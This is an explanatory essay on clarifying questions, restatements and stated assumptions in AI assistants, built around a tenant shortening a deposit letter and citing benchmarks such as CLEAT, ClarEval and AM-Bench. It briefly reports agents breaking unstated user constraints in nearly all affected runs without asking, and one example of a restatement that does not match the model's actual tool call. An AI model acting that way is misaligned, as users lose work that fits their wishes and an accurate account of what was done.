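A useful question names the missing detail. If the assistant asks the tenant "Could you tell me more about what you need?", she has to work out which detail it lacks, but if it asks "Is there a length limit?", she knows what to supply. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of deliberately incomplete problems. The task was to find an odd number t below 23 such that the product of t and t + 2 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a certain number, which the problem omitted.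 A model trained with the paper's method, also called CLEAT, asked for the number, learned that it was 23 and found the answer, 17. Models trained in two other ways assumed a number and solved the wrong problem.

The possible answers to a clarifying question also have to lead to different results. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline should ask when the user has to arrive, not which airline they prefer.

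The user must also be able to answer the question. The tenant may not know whether she wants a "letter before claim", the formal warning people in England normally send before they sue, but she knows whether she is prepared to sue. The assistant shouldn't ask for anything it could look up, such as the date she moved out, which is in her draft.

A model can ask a clear question and still miss the mistake that a request is based on. In one test, a simulated user claimed that English adjectives go in order of word length, and asked whether "awful huge" or "huge awful" was right in a longer phrase. Three models asked for clarification. The CLEAT model questioned the rule, and the user accepted the correction. The other two did not question the rule, and they got the wrong answer by applying it.

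### Open questions and offered options

An open question can reveal an intent the assistant hasn't considered, as with the form that takes 500 characters, but the answer may be too vague to use. If the assistant asks the tenant what she needs the shorter version for, she may reply "to send to him". A question that lists options is quicker to answer. It also shows her which readings the assistant is considering, and may help her notice a choice she had missed.

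The options in a clarifying question can presuppose something the user never accepted. Suppose a tenant writes only that she would rather not take things further, and the assistant asks, "Do you want to threaten court action politely or firmly?" Both options assume that she wants to threaten court action. If she picks "politely" because it sounds less bad, the assistant may treat the threat as something she asked for. To reject the threat, she has to object to the question instead of answering it.

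A clarifying question can seem to cover every possible answer and still leave one out. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) had language models ask about a person's hidden goals in planning puzzles. One model asked whether the robot should "move all packages or just some of them". Neither option fits a person who doesn't care about the packages.

A more neutral question for the tenant would be "What should the letter say about what happens if he doesn't pay?" The assistant could let her choose between keeping her last sentence, naming the formal steps she would take, and leaving the consequences out, and add "something else" with room to type. The extra option lets her reject the whole list without having to correct the assistant. If it were just "other", with no room to type, the assistant would learn only that its list was wrong. The extra option can't fix a loaded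 question, because after "How should the letter threaten him?", "something else" sounds like another kind of threat.

A fixed template can help keep the wording neutral. For questions about missing information, Huang and colleagues give the template "Could you tell me:" followed by the missing item. The description of the item can still contain an assumption ("the date of the court hearing" assumes there is a hearing), and the template doesn't offer a list of options, even when choosing from one would be easier for the user.

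### One question or several, first or midway

An assistant that needs several details can ask for them together or one at a time. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) compared eleven coding agents on programming tasks with information removed. GPT5-Coder tended to put its questions into one message, and took 1.49 turns on average to get the details it recovered. Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.40 turns. It would ask about a data type, wait for the answer and only then ask about the sort order.

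Asking questions together works well when they are independent, as those two are, but less well when one answer decides whether the next question matters. If the tenant is sending an email, she doesn't need to read a question about the form's character limit.

Tests of clarification differ in how they score a model that asks several questions at once. ClarEval counts turns but not the questions in each turn, so it favours long lists. UserGym, a set of simulated conversations that Huang and colleagues used for CLEAT, has one exercise that deducts marks for asking about several details at once. The same model could therefore do well on ClarEval and badly on that exercise, and neither score shows which approach real users prefer.

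An assistant can also start work before it asks. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a separate clarifier model that monitors a customer-service agent and steps in after the agent has used a tool. In one example, the agent's first tool call fails because a detail is missing, and the clarifier asks the customer for it. Waiting avoids questions about details that turn out not to matter. Acting before asking is safe for looking up an order, but not for an action the agent can't undo. The tenant's assistant could write a draft first, since she may find it easier to say whether she wants her last sentence back after seeing the letter without it.

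As Deng and colleagues let these agents ask more questions per task, the success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They think the extra exchanges clutter the conversation and distract the agent.

### Why ratings of single replies discourage questions

Developers train assistants partly on ratings from people or other models that compare two replies to the same request. If the raters see only the assistant's next message, a clarifying question looks like a reply that hasn't yet answered the request.

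Suppose ten raters imagine being the tenant. Seven imagine wanting the wording trimmed, and three imagine wanting only the demand for money. They compare a trimmed letter with the question "trimmed wording, or only the demand?" The seven prefer the letter because it is already what they want, so the developer records the letter as the better response, and the assistant learns to guess the most common intent instead of asking.

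Letting raters see the whole conversation doesn't fully solve this. On the scale used earlier, the right draft scores 10 and the wrong one 4. If having to answer a question takes off 1 point, asking gives everyone a result of 9. The trimmed letter gives seven people 10 and three people 4, an average of 8.2. Asking is better on average, but seven of the ten would still vote for the letter. Training therefore has to average the value of the results across people with different intents, not just count votes.

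Deng and colleagues argue that rating the questions themselves rewards fluent writing, which leads models towards safe, generic questions. To test this, they trained one clarifier on a language model's judgements of question quality and another on how much each question revealed about the customer's goal. The agent succeeded on 18.3% of retail tasks with either clarifier. On airline tasks, which neither clarifier had seen in training, it succeeded 8.0% of the time with the first, 17.3% with the second and 14.3% with none. This fits the argument, but there were only 50 airline tasks, so the gap between the two clarifiers is fewer than five tasks per run, too few to establish it.

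### Judging questions by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, judge a question by the responses it allows the model to give. They simulate how users with different interpretations would reply, have the model respond to each, and prefer the question if those responses suit the users better than an immediate answer would. In the tenant's case, they would judge the question by both drafts it makes possible.

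*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri et al., 2024) describes an earlier method, in which a model improves by training on its own questions. The model questions a simulated user who has a hidden profile. Another model, which can see the profile, has already written a good reply for that user. If a conversation leads the questioning model to assign this reply a higher probability, the conversation becomes training data. The model trains on these conversations and repeats the process. No person has to rate the questions, but the method needs a model that can write a good reply from the profile.

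#### Rewards for reduced uncertainty

Deng and colleagues' reward, from June 2026, uses a written statement of what the customer really wants. The clarifier estimates the probability of that statement before and after the exchange:

R = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

L is the length of the goal in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Dividing by L stops long goals from producing larger rewards. The reward is positive if the exchange made the true goal more probable, and zero if the clarifier didn't ask. It can also be negative, which teaches the clarifier not to ask when the conversation already contains enough information.

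A very talkative simulated user would spoil this, because the clarifier could ask "what do you want?" and collect the whole goal. Deng and colleagues therefore trained with a strict simulated user who reveals details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. This prevents the shortcut, but it also trains the clarifier to avoid open questions, even if real people would answer them. The clarifier may never learn to ask the tenant what the letter is for.

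Deng and colleagues trained a small clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on retail tasks and paired it with five different agents. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, whereas an untrained clarifier almost five times as large lowered it slightly, to 23.0%. With the agent they studied most closely, training reduced how often the clarifier stepped in from 4.2 to 1.3 times per task and raised success from 14.9% to 17.8%. That gain is small, but the same agent succeeded on only 18% of tasks when it had the customer's full intent from the start, so most of its failures had other causes and better questions could hardly have achieved more.

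#### CLEAT

A question can make the goal clearer without improving the result, as the choice between two flights showed. CLEAT, from October 2026, therefore measures the result directly. During training, it stops a conversation at some point and runs several continuations for the same simulated user. In some of them the assistant first asks a particular question, and in the others it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something of its own accord. The value of the question is

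value = average result after asking − average result of carrying on.

This resembles the value of information from decision theory, but it is measured for the actual assistant rather than an ideal one, so an answer the assistant ignores is worth nothing. In one travel task, a simulated user asked for "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied this remark into a search, which failed. The trained model interpreted it as a request for a single airline and found a suitable itinerary. Training therefore made the same question more valuable, though it can also make a question less valuable if the assistant learns to manage without the answer.

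Running every possible question this way would take too long, so CLEAT trains a small additional model, the controller, to predict each question's value. The controller chooses which questions to try during training and keeps learning as the assistant changes. After training, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it if that value is above zero.

Huang and colleagues compared CLEAT with other training methods on the same small model, Qwen3-4B. One of their tests, IN3, mixes vague and clear instructions to check whether the assistant asks only about the vague ones.

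| Training | Right decision on whether to ask (IN3) | Missing details recovered (IN3) | Travel planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 54.3% | 26.7% |
| Imitating good examples | 77.5% | 63.2% | 50.5% |
| Reward for the final result | 66.1% | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| Reward for reduced uncertainty, after Deng and colleagues | 66.7% | 53.7% | 43.8% |
| CLEAT | 84.0% | 67.6% | 63.7% |

CLEAT asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions, and it was right about whether to ask in 83.95% of cases across vague and clear instructions. Size alone helped much less. An untrained model with 14 billion parameters made the right decision 70.1% of the time. Rewards for the final result or for reduced uncertainty helped with travel planning but barely changed decisions about whether to ask, and imitating examples worked better than either reward. Although CLEAT usually asked about vague instructions,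 it left about a third of the missing details unresolved.

Huang and colleagues also tested a version of CLEAT that changed only how it chose which questions to try in training, using information gain. This version beat unguided selection in four of six tests. On airline customer service it did worse, with a success rate of 23.3%, compared with 26.7% for unguided selection and 35.0% for the full method. The researchers suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

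CLEAT can subtract a penalty for each question, but it sets that penalty to zero when a test doesn't specify one, as with IN3. It therefore learned to ask whenever the expected improvement was positive, however small, which helps explain its high ask rate. A version that penalized questions for taking users' time would probably ask less. A language model also played the users and judged many of the answers. Training on real people this way would be hard, because they can't go back to the same point in a conversation and continue it five times.

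### Testing agents on incomplete tasks

Ambig-SWE (Vijayvargiya et al., ICLR 2026) tests agents on bug reports with details removed. It compares agents given the full report, agents given only the shortened one, and agents that can also ask a simulated user about what is missing. This makes it possible to measure separately how much the missing details hurt performance and how well agents recover them.

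ClarEval measures how well agents ask clarifying questions. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 750 programming problems in three ways: leaving out the goal, leaving out technical requirements, or replacing a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". Three engineers checked the rewrites. A script played the user, answering "sort it descending", for example, if the agent asked about the order. The agents were told to seek clarification, so the test doesn't measure whether they would do so unprompted.

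| Agent | Missing requirements named in first message | Missing requirements recovered by the end | Average turn of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 66% | 95% | 1.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 93% | 1.90 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 59% | 64% | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 64% | 2.40 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 59% | 40% | 1.58 |

Aider, a coding tool running on GPT-5, looks quick in the last column only because that average excludes details an agent never recovered. Aider's first message was about as good as Qwen3-Coder's, but it went on to recover far fewer details. A good opening question is therefore weak evidence that an agent will follow up well. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

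GPT-4o did worst on problems with vague terms. When it wrote code straight from the altered problems, it solved 6.7% of those with a vague term, 9.8% of those with no goal and 10.4% of those with missing requirements. With the gaps filled in, it solved 89%. The drop is so large partly because the reviewers kept only problems that nobody could solve without making assumptions. The order makes sense because a missing goal is easy to notice, while a vague term such as "clean up" looks like a complete instruction.

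#### Which gaps agents ask about

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a different team than CLEAT, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It uses 48 computer tasks, each with six incomplete versions in which the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do) were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, for a total of 20,160 runs.

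AM-Bench estimated what answers to the agents' questions would have achieved, without actually answering them. Whenever an agent asked something, AM-Bench replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. With complete instructions, 76.5% of runs succeeded, meaning that the agent finished the work and kept to the constraints.

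| What was unclear | Success without answers | Estimated success with answers | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% | 6.6 |
| Goal, missing | 12.5% | 36.6% | 24.1 |
| Context, ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% | 6.6 |
| Context, missing | 19.4% | 29.1% | 9.6 |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% | 3.1 |
| Constraints, missing | 0.0% | 3.2% | 3.2 |

The gain depends on how often agents asked and how much an answer would help. Agents often couldn't proceed without a goal, so some stopped to ask, but they could proceed without the constraints. They finished 77.5% of the tasks with missing constraints, slightly more than with complete instructions, and broke the unstated rules in nearly all of them. Since all those runs failed, a gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in only about 4% of them.

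Users do have rules they haven't told the assistant about, so it can be reasonable to fail an assistant for breaking one, though this may seem unfair. The tenant may not want the landlord to learn her new address, but if it appears in her draft, an assistant has no obvious reason to ask about it. To ask specifically about the address, the assistant would already have to suspect the rule. It could ask "Is there anything he shouldn't see?" without suspecting the rule, but strict simulated users discourage open questions of that kind.

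The harness, which is the software around the model, had a larger effect than the model on how often agents asked questions. Agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Developers may therefore get more questions by changing the harness, without new training.

#### Using the answers

Sikes and Sreedharan's planning puzzles, from November 2026, give reason to doubt the assumption behind the AM-Bench estimates that an answer supplies everything missing and the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. In each puzzle, a person has told a robot only some of their goals. The model sees those goals and a plan the person wrote while mistaken about the robot's situation, and has to name all of the person's goals. None of the four models asked a question until the prompt told it to, although the first prompts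 only asked for the person's goals.

Three of the models then wrote questions, and a fifth model that knew the goals answered them. Adding these answers to otherwise identical prompts raised Gemma-4-26B from 13% to 42% correct on puzzles about stacking blocks, but left it within four points of its earlier score on the other four kinds. Qwen3.5-27B improved from 19% to 27% on the block puzzles but got worse on the rest, falling from 52% to 37% on puzzles about planetary rovers. On average, 36% of its answers also included goals the person didn't have, up from 11%.

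Sikes and Sreedharan did not score the questions, so the questions may not have caused the drop. The simulated person sometimes gave false information and sometimes listed the goals, which should have made the puzzle easy. Mistral-Small-24B asked the most questions, about six per puzzle compared with Gemma's two, but solved only 7% of the block puzzles.

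## Restating the request to check understanding

When an assistant restates a request, the user can check its understanding before the work begins. Her answer to a clarifying question helps only if the assistant uses it properly, and without a restatement she can't see whether it has, or how it has interpreted a request it asked nothing about. How much she learns from a restatement depends on what the assistant includes in it.

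### Echoes and informative restatements

Suppose the assistant replies to the tenant's "make this shorter" with one of these:

1. "You'd like this message to be shorter."
2. "You'd like a shorter message to your landlord about getting your deposit back."
3. "You'd like a shorter message that keeps the date you left, the state of the flat and the sum he owes, and drops the polite closing line."

The first restatement repeats the tenant's words. She will agree with it whatever she wants, so her agreement shows only that the assistant received them. The second restatement shows that the assistant has read the draft and worked out who it is for, which would help if she had pasted in the wrong text. But she would agree with it whether she wanted the wording trimmed or everything cut except the demand for her money.

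The third settles two things she left open. She will object to keeping the part about the state of the flat if she wants only the demand, and to the words "polite closing line" if she meant her last sentence as a warning.

A clarifying question probably wouldn't have brought out that last objection, because an assistant that mistakes the warning for a pleasantry has no reason to ask about it. It can still write the third restatement, which only has to list what it plans to keep and drop. A restatement can therefore expose an intent the assistant never considered, but only if it is specific. If the assistant writes "you'd like the main points in fewer words", the tenant will assume that her warning is one of the main points.

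Bayes' rule shows how much a "yes" is worth. The tenant would say yes to the echo in any case, so the earlier probabilities of 0.7 for trimmed wording and 0.3 for only the demand stay the same. Now suppose the assistant proposes to keep her account of the flat. A tenant who wants only the demand should object, but perhaps one in five skims the sentence and says yes anyway. After a yes, the probability that she wants trimmed wording is:

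0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92

If half of them said yes anyway, it would be 0.82. If the right draft scores 10 and the wrong one 4, the restatement raises the expected score by 1.44 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, compared with 1.8 for a question that gets a clear answer. The restatement can still be the better choice, because saying yes takes less effort than answering a question, and seven tenants in ten only have to say yes. This arithmetic assumes the restatement doesn't change what the tenant wants, which isn't always true.

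A more detailed restatement makes a "yes" more informative but gives the tenant more to read. If the tenant just answers "no" to a long restatement, the assistant has to guess which detail was wrong.

### Confirmation in spoken dialogue systems

Engineers dealt with a version of this problem in the 1990s, when they built telephone services that answered spoken enquiries. Speech recognition was unreliable, so the services had to check what callers had said. Explicit confirmation used a separate question, such as "So you want to travel to Amsterdam?" Implicit confirmation included the service's interpretation in the next question, such as "When do you want to travel to Amsterdam?" Implicit confirmation is quicker when the interpretation is right, because the caller simply answers the question. When it is wrong, the caller has to reject an assumption in the question, which people find awkward.

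Both methods mostly repeat the caller's own words. This was useful on the telephone because the service might have misheard the station's name, and pilots read instructions back to air traffic controllers for the same reason. Typed words reach an assistant intact, so a user learns little from seeing them repeated. A user who dictates to an assistant, however, may be misheard just as the caller could be.

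Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, studied how callers reacted to explicit and implicit confirmation. Twenty people telephoned two Dutch train timetable services and made three enquiries with each, 120 conversations in all. One service used only explicit confirmation and the other mostly implicit. Both also assumed that callers wanted to travel the same day unless they said otherwise, so some errors came from this assumption rather than from speech recognition mistakes. Callers reacted to both kinds of error in much the same way.

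Some of these conversations went badly. One caller asked for a train from Eindhoven to Reuver, and the service asked what day they wanted to go to Winsum. When the caller corrected it, the service changed the destination to Utrecht. It then asked explicitly whether they wanted to go to Zutphen at eight that evening, which was right except for the station. The caller said no and repeated the right station, but the service discarded everything it had collected and started over.

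| Callers' replies | Explicit, reading correct | Explicit, reading wrong | Implicit, reading correct | Implicit, reading wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Silence | 0% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Contained "no" or similar | 0% | 56.6% | 0% | 15.4% |
| Corrected a detail | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Unusual word order | 3.3% | 4.4% | 1.2% | 26.9% |

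Callers had to work harder to correct a wrong implicit confirmation than a wrong explicit one. They used about twice as many words and more often rearranged their sentences to stress the correction ("Where I want to go to is Amsterdam"). When they spoke at all, they nearly always corrected the detail, but they seldom said "no". Even after a wrong explicit confirmation, which is a yes/no question, only 57% of replies contained "no", and 6% contained "yes", as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel".

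A service that listened only for "no" would therefore have missed many errors. Krahmer and colleagues correctly classified 96% of exchanges as containing an error or not, using only whether the caller had confirmed and how many details they had corrected. Always guessing "no error" would have been right 68% of the time. People had labelled the replies by hand, so a service relying on its own speech recognition would do worse.

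The figures call for caution because only 29 of the exchanges involved a wrong implicit confirmation. Krahmer and colleagues also left 44 exchanges out of the table, including all those in which callers accepted a wrong reading, by accident or on purpose. The table therefore can't show which method let more errors through, which is what a designer would most want to know. It does show how much effort callers put into correcting the errors they noticed.

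They recommend starting with implicit confirmation, switching to explicit confirmation when the caller's replies suggest a problem, and switching back once the conversation is going well again. A chat assistant could similarly mention its interpretation in passing, and wait for a yes only after a user has corrected it. It would need to word those mentions carefully, since "How long should he have to pay before you start a claim?" is as loaded as asking whether to threaten court action politely or firmly.

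### Tests and descriptions of code

An assistant can restate a request correctly and still do the work wrong. It can reduce this risk by showing its interpretation in a form closer to the finished work. For the deposit letter, it might show the tenant the first two lines of the new version, which would also convey the tone.

Programmers can use a test to check that a request has been understood. A test pairs an input with the output the program should give. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system built on this idea. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that returns true if a text "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore", but has exactly two sequences in mind. TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs and tests, then asks the user whether "aa_bb_cc"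 should return true. The user says no, and TiCoder discards every program that returns true for it.

TiCoder chooses which test to show by running all of them on all the candidate programs and scoring each test:

score = (size of the smaller group) / (size of the larger group)

The two groups are the programs that pass the test and those that fail it. If two of five programs pass, the score is 2/3. If all five pass, it is zero, even if the test accurately describes what the user wants. Such a test is equivalent to an echo, since it fits every reading the system is considering. Like information gain, the score doesn't reflect how much the difference between two programs matters to the user.

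Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method on 15 programmers. In each of three short tasks, they had to pick the correct program from a set of suggestions or decide that none was correct. The full set contained one correct program and four faulty ones written by GPT-3.5. Each participant used a different assistant for each task. The first assistant displayed all five programs. The second showed two tests and asked whether each should pass, and the third showed the inputs of the same tests and asked what the outputs should be. The second and third assistants then removed the programs that didn't fit the answers.

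| | No tests | User accepts or rejects tests | User supplies the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Self-reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Accepting or rejecting tests more than doubled the share of correct results, while the improvement from supplying outputs was not statistically significant. Both methods reduced mental load. The differences in time were not statistically significant either, so at least in this small study, checking two restatements first did not make the whole job take noticeably longer.

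Part of the improvement came from having fewer programs to look at, usually three or four instead of five. The method is meant to work this way, but it means the study doesn't show whether the tests also gave people a clearer idea of what they were looking for. The researchers also set the tasks, so they could mark the participants' answers, but the results are little evidence of whether a test can bring out a user's own preference.

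One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from zero. Everyone who saw the test "[1, 2, 4, 6] gives 0" correctly accepted it. When the assistant hid the output and asked for it, half of the participants answered 3. They had overlooked the zero, and seeing the right answer had presumably reminded the others of it. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted a test that wrongly gave 3. On the task with the underscores, though, both tests had wrong outputs, and everyone asked to accept or reject them rejected them. Participants evidently didn't approve everything the assistant showed them, but they may be less reliable on details they would have got wrong themselves.

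In TiCoder, a mistaken answer removes every correct program, so the researchers consider it essential that users can skip a test. They also ran TiCoder with four language models and a simulated user who always answered correctly. Within five tests, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose by an average of about 46 percentage points. Real users would benefit less, given how often the programmers in the study made mistakes.

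Many people who want a program can't read tests. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in spreadsheets with a system that translates a model's code back into plain language, so that the user can see what the code does and how to word a request that produces it. Because the description is based on the code, it can reveal mistakes that a restatement of the request would miss. For example, someone might ask for the number of late payers, and the model might count everyone who paid after the fifth of the month. The description "count the rows with a payment date after the 5th" shows the user which deadline the model assumed, while "count the late payers" would restate the request correctly without showing the deadline.

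An assistant could describe a letter in the same way. If it wrote "This version asks for the money and no longer mentions taking things further", the tenant would see at once that her warning was gone. The description has to be accurate, and a model that misread the sentence might write "removed a closing pleasantry". She would probably notice that too, as long as the assistant mentioned the line.

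### Plans for approval

For longer tasks, an assistant can present a plan and wait for approval. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, a member of the company's technical staff, describes asking its coding agent for a plan that begins with the decisions he is most likely to change, such as how the program stores its data and anything users will see. Routine changes go at the bottom because he trusts the model with those. This way he sees the informative part of the restatement first and doesn't have to approve a long list of things he already asked for.

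Shihipar also asks for mock-ups when he can't describe what he wants. He calls the criteria he hasn't stated "unknown knowns", which seem too obvious to write down but which he would recognise if he saw them. These resemble the unspoken standards discussed earlier. For a page of data, for example, he requests four very different designs to react to. The tenant might find it easier to choose between two opening lines than to explain how firm she wants to sound.

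He argues that it is better to find such things out early, because a small change to a specification can lead to a very different program, and an agent may have trouble undoing its earlier work. The company behind Cursor, an AI code editor, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about plans. Its instructions for GPT-5, reproduced in OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, tell the model to "almost never" ask whether to proceed with a plan, and instead to make the changes and let the user accept or reject them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* similarly advises developers who want more autonomous work to have the model first do everything it already has permission to do, so that the user approves "a concrete, reviewable result".

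Finished work is the most informative restatement because it settles every detail, but it also takes the longest to check. Cursor lets the user reject proposed edits with a click, but the user still has to read them and notice what is wrong. For the deposit letter that takes a minute, so a plan would waste time. For a change that touches forty files, a user may well spot a wrong assumption in the first lines of a plan and miss it in the code. Neither side offers measurements. Shihipar describes his own habits with his employer's product, and Cursor reports only that its prompt improved performance on longer tasks.

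A plan also can't cover what nobody knows yet, so Shihipar has the agent keep a file of notes. If it has to depart from the plan, it picks the cautious option, records the departure and keeps going. After a long session, he has the agent check his understanding by quizzing him about what it changed, and he accepts the work only once he has answered everything correctly.

### Rewording and repetition as aids to the model

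Restating a request can also improve a model's answer even if the user never sees the restatement. In *Rephrase and Respond* (2023), an early version of this, Yihe Deng and colleagues told the model to rephrase and expand a question before answering it, and reported more accurate answers.

Repeating the prompt word for word can also help. Most language models can't use later words in a prompt when they process earlier ones. If a list of possible answers comes before the question, for instance, the model can't use the question when it processes the list. When the prompt appears twice, the model can use the whole first copy as it processes the second. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested this on Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models. When the models answered without reasoning first, repetition improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none. The answers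 didn't get longer, and they took no extra time, since models can process the words of a prompt in parallel.

Repeating the request had a neutral to slightly positive effect when reasoning was switched on. Reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the user's request as they reason, so a second copy may add little. Since most leading models now reason before they answer, repeating the request is probably most useful with small, fast models.

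An earlier study, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), found that repeating the question made no difference on three standard sets of factual questions. The two results may be compatible. A prompt on such a test can be a long passage followed by a question, and the model can reread the passage with the question in mind only if the whole prompt is repeated, not just the question.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends a more selective kind of repetition for long documents, in which the developer asks Claude to quote the relevant passages before starting the task. This helps Claude focus on those passages and ignore the rest. Quoting, like repeating the whole prompt, leaves the user's words unchanged.

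Rephrasing and expanding a request is riskier because the model has to fill gaps. It might expand "make this shorter" into "cut this to under 100 words and keep a friendly tone". It then works from the expanded version, and the user never learns that it added a word limit and a tone. If the assistant showed her the expanded request, it would serve as an informative restatement that she could correct.

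### Advice on opening with the user's goal

OpenAI recommended visible restatements when it released GPT-5 in 2025. For tasks in which the model uses tools such as web search, it gave developers a sample instruction: "Always begin by rephrasing the user's goal in a friendly, clear, and concise manner". The model should then outline its plan and report on each step. OpenAI said this makes an agent's work easier to follow, especially when the work takes a long time.

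The example given with this advice is about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes that it will check a live weather service and give the temperature in both Fahrenheit and Celsius "so it matches your preference". This does more than repeat the request, because a user who has no such preference can object. But the model's request to the weather service specifies only Fahrenheit. The model could convert the figure itself, so this isn't necessarily an error, but a user who approved the restatement would have no assurance that the answer would match it.

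OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* asks for less. It suggests one or two sentences that acknowledge the request and state the first step, so that the model seems more responsive to users who are waiting for text to appear. Repeating the request is enough for that, but stating the first step can also be informative. For example, "I'll start by cutting the part about the flat" would let the tenant object straight away.

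OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* gives no advice about restating the user's goal. Its suggested prompts tell the model not to stop after acknowledging a request or proposing a plan, because GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making an assumption. However, if the user asked only for a plan, carrying it out would also misread the request. In the guide's sample policy for the older GPT-5.6, a model asked only for a plan may inspect files and report back, but may not change anything.

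Anthropic offers developers an instruction for skipping introductions: "Respond directly without preamble." It is meant for products where any opening sentence gets in the way, and a developer who wants only the shortened letter, ready to paste into a form, has good reason to use it. But it also removes the place where an assistant would normally say how it read the request.

When an assistant restates a request and starts work without waiting for a reply, the restatement works as a check only if the user reads it in time and can interrupt. Until recently, interrupting an agent often meant stopping it and losing work. GPT-6 has a feature called mid-turn steering, which lets an app pass on a correction while the model is working and keeps what it has already completed. An agent can then state its reading of the request and begin at once, and a user who spots a mistake can correct it without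 starting over, though a user who is away won't see it until the work is done.

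## Stating assumptions without over-explaining

A user who comes back to finished work needs to know which assumptions the assistant made, but even a short job involves dozens. To shorten the tenant's message, the assistant has to assume that she wants the result in English, that the sum in her draft is right, and that her last sentence is or isn't a warning. If it listed every assumption above a four-line message, she would probably skip the list and miss the one about the warning.

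### Which assumptions to state

An assumption is worth stating when the assistant could well be wrong about it, when a mistake would change the result, and when the user would have trouble spotting that mistake in the result itself. Most of the assumptions behind the tenant's letter fail at least one of these conditions:

| Assumption | Could it be wrong? | Would a mistake matter? | Would she miss it? | State it? |
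|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the letter in English | Hardly | Yes | No | No |
| Half a page is short enough | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| She doesn't mind "moved out" instead of "vacated" | Yes | Hardly | Perhaps | No |
| Her last sentence is padding | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

The table applies when she reads the letter before it goes out. If the assistant will send the letter for her, it should ask first.

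English contract law has a similar test for what people can leave unwritten. In *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939), Lord Justice MacKinnon imagined an officious bystander suggesting a term to two parties as they negotiate. If both would testily answer "Oh, of course!", the term is part of their contract even though nobody wrote it down. If the bystander asked the tenant, "You do want the sum he owes you to stay the same?", she would say "of course", so the assistant needn't mention it. But she might well mind losing the last sentence, so the assistant should mention that change.

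The answer depends on how the bystander words his question, and the UK Supreme Court stressed in *Marks and Spencer v BNP Paribas* (2015) that courts must word it with great care. If he asked, "You'd like the padding taken out?", the tenant would say "of course", and so would an assistant that mistook her warning for padding. He has to ask about the specific sentence. Even then, the assistant is guessing how the tenant would reply, so the test won't reveal an assumption that the assistant is confident about but wrong. It is safer for the assistant to mention any whole sentence it removed, even if the sentence seemed dispensable.

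### Wording and placement

A useful statement of an assumption includes its effect and a way to change it: "I read your last sentence as a warning that you may go further, so I kept it. If you didn't mean it that way, you can delete it without changing anything else." The tenant can check this in a few seconds. If the assistant instead writes "I made some assumptions about tone, so let me know if you'd like changes," she has to find out what they were.

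The most important part of a stated assumption is its effect on the response. "I assumed this was a formal letter" may mean nothing to a user who has never written one, but from "so I added a deadline of 14 days for him to pay" she knows what to look at. The instructions for changing it can be very short, unless one change requires another. If she drops the deadline, for instance, the sentence about what happens after it has to go too.

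For a short letter, a note about an assumption works best after the text, because the user can look back at the sentence it refers to. The assistant should keep the note clearly separate, or the user may copy it along with the letter. An assumption that could make the whole answer useless belongs at the start. If the user asks for a report on recovering deposits, the assistant should state in the first line that it covers England, since Scotland has different rules and the user may otherwise read four pages before noticing.

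In a long answer, the assistant could put each assumption beside the passage it affects, but readers may overlook it there. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) offers a little evidence from clarifying questions. All or nearly all participants in one study answered the assistants' questions, but only one of ten in the next study answered them directly. One assistant in the second study wrote longer answers and sometimes put its questions in the middle, and participants more often reported scanning these answers for what they needed. The numbers are tiny, and length and placement changed together, so the study can't separate their effects.

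### Unstated assumptions in research reports

Wrong assumptions are especially hard to notice in reports by deep research agents, which run many searches and write at length with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests how these agents handle incomplete questions, using UNDERSPEC-DR, a framework from October 2026.

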